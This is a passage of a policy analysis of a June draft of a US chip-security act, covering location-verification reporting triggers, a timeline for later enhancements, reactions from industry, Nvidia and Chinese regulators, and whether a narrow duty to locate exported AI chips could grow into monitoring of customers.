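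This looks like a gain for owners, but the June draft also changes what triggers a report. The original duty to report depended on credible information that something was wrong. The new draft would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, which could happen when a chip is broken, disconnected or waiting in a warehouse.

Suppose a damaged cable cuts off the data centre in Johor, and its 1,000 chips miss a monthly check. Under the original text, the exporter would have had nothing to report, because a known network fault is not credible information of diversion. Under a reporting rule based on the June text, the exporter might have to report all 1,000. The draft directs Commerce to allow a reasonable time for verifying or repairing the mechanism, so a repair within a few days should prevent the report. How much this protects owners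 depends on how long Commerce allows.

The change makes some sense for enforcement, since a smuggled chip may stop replying, and a company that waited for credible evidence might never report it. But supporters cannot cite the June draft to show that the authorities would hear only about suspicious chips. They would need a final rule that required evidence beyond a missed reply.

### Later enhancements

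The June draft gives Commerce several chances to add to the first set of mechanisms. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the latest dates would be as follows.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirements | December 2027 |
| First assessment of enhancements | December 2028 |
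| Last of the annual assessments | December 2031 |
| Last date for requirements based on that assessment | December 2033 |

Commerce would use the assessments to look for ways to detect diversion and to "identify and monitor smuggling intermediaries". It would also examine any method it considered appropriate for preventing the unauthorised use, access or exploitation of chips. That is broad enough to include workload verification, which the draft no longer names.

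Commerce would have to consult the public, estimate costs, consider whether a new mechanism would add vulnerabilities, and report to Congress. It would also have to "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk". These are useful steps, but Commerce could then impose the mechanism without another vote in Congress.

The draft's explicit duty to prioritise confidentiality covers only the enhancements. For the first mechanisms, Commerce must consult privacy experts and align the requirements with best practice. It can waive any of the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and meet other conditions, but a serious loss of privacy would not by itself justify a waiver.

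### Supporters, industry and Beijing

The act's supporters mostly give security reasons. Huizenga told Ripon Advance that it would spread the best security practices and support the Trump administration's plan for AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said it would make American chips harder to steal, according to Capitol Releases. In the original bill, Congress also expected reliable checks to benefit foreign buyers by allowing more flexible export rules and larger shipments to partner countries. The June draft would make the checks compulsory but keeps only part of that benefit, asking Commerce to recommend where controls could be relaxed.

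The Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly argues that checks would allow more exports. This is a good argument from the point of view of a buyer in Malaysia, who may prefer a monitored chip to none. It would be better still if the law gave companies that accepted a check a faster or longer-lasting licence.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Foster told MIT Technology Review that when the two sides privately discussed the technical details, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview.

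Foster's account is second-hand, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But the account is consistent with what Nvidia has done since. The company requires its foreign cloud customers to run tracking software, so it presumably thinks the software works. The association's doubts may apply more to smaller chip designers, which would have to build such a system from scratch. Even a feasible check can reveal more than an owner should have to disclose.

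In Nvidia's best-known public statement, from August 2025, its chief security officer wrote that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware and should never contain them. The company compared deliberate backdoors to the accidental flaws that chipmakers hurry to fix, and argued that no one can safely build a secret weakness that only the right people can use. It accepted monitoring tools that customers knew about and chose to use.

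The argument is persuasive against secret access and remote shutdown, but the June draft calls for neither. Nvidia's point about choice is more relevant because an exporter could not decline a required check. However, Nvidia's own rule on Fleet Intelligence weakens the point.

Chinese regulators had prompted the statement. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and to American experts' claims that the technology to track and shut down Nvidia's chips was already mature. It asked for documents and cited China's laws on cybersecurity and personal data. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control.

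The regulator's concern about future chips has some basis, although it produced no public evidence of a backdoor and China had commercial reasons to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. The June draft covers exports to any foreign country, so a chip sold lawfully to a Chinese company would need an approved mechanism, and Commerce could record where the chip was and who used it. A Chinese buyer could reasonably object to that even if nobody could switch the chip off. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to put the chip measures in the defence bill, calling the restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

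### Whether a narrow duty would grow

Critics fear that a simple location check would lead to much wider monitoring. The argument can be set out like this:

1. The act would create a system for checking chips and a record of their users.
2. A chip's location cannot tell officials who is using it remotely or for what.
3. Officials will want to know, and extending an existing system is easier than creating a new one.
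4. Neither the law nor the chips' design would prevent the extension.
5. A duty to show where a chip is will therefore become a duty to report on customers and their work.

The act would create more of the system under some verification mechanisms than others. Delay-based checks need landmark servers, device keys that outsiders can query, and software at the owner's site, while audits and company certificates need none of these. But the record of locations and users could exist under any mechanism, so later rules could build on it even in a country that allowed only audits.

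The point about remote use is hard to dispute. The AI Overwatch Act, also attached to the defence bill, is partly aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips in foreign data centres over the internet, according to Faisal. Under the June draft, Commerce would already look for mechanisms that reveal whether somebody has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, although the first requirements would cover only diversion.

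The evidence about what officials will do next is mixed. Foster, one of the act's two lead sponsors in the House, has already told MIT Technology Review of plans for a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect. This would turn a system for finding smuggled chips into one for controlling who may run advanced chips. But the act itself has become narrower. It dropped the required studies of workload verification and of altering smuggled chips, and added the limits on kill switches and hardware. Rehman suspects that industry pressure also lengthened the deadlines. Companies with money to spend on lobbying can evidently push back, though they may not choose to defend their customers' privacy.

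The technical barrier is also fairly good against inspecting customers' work but nearly useless against identifying them. A program that can only sign timing challenges cannot check what customers compute. Extending the system to do so would require different software with access to load data or to the chip's memory, and it would bring back all the problems of usage logs. Adding customers' names to a record would take almost no work, and a cloud company usually has them already.

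Even with the barrier against inspecting owners' work, the maker could replace the location software or firmware with a version that inspects it. A component physically able to report only location would be safer, but the clause that spares owners new hardware also leaves makers with no obligation to build one. Publishing the code and letting owners refuse updates would help, but the June draft requires neither.

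The legal barriers are mostly procedural. Commerce would have to study an enhancement, consult the public and inform Congress before requiring it, which would give opponents time to organise. A licence to operate chips would go well beyond detecting diversion and would probably need a new law, as Foster's plan implies. But by reading "end user" broadly, Commerce could start recording the names of remote customers before it requires any enhancement.
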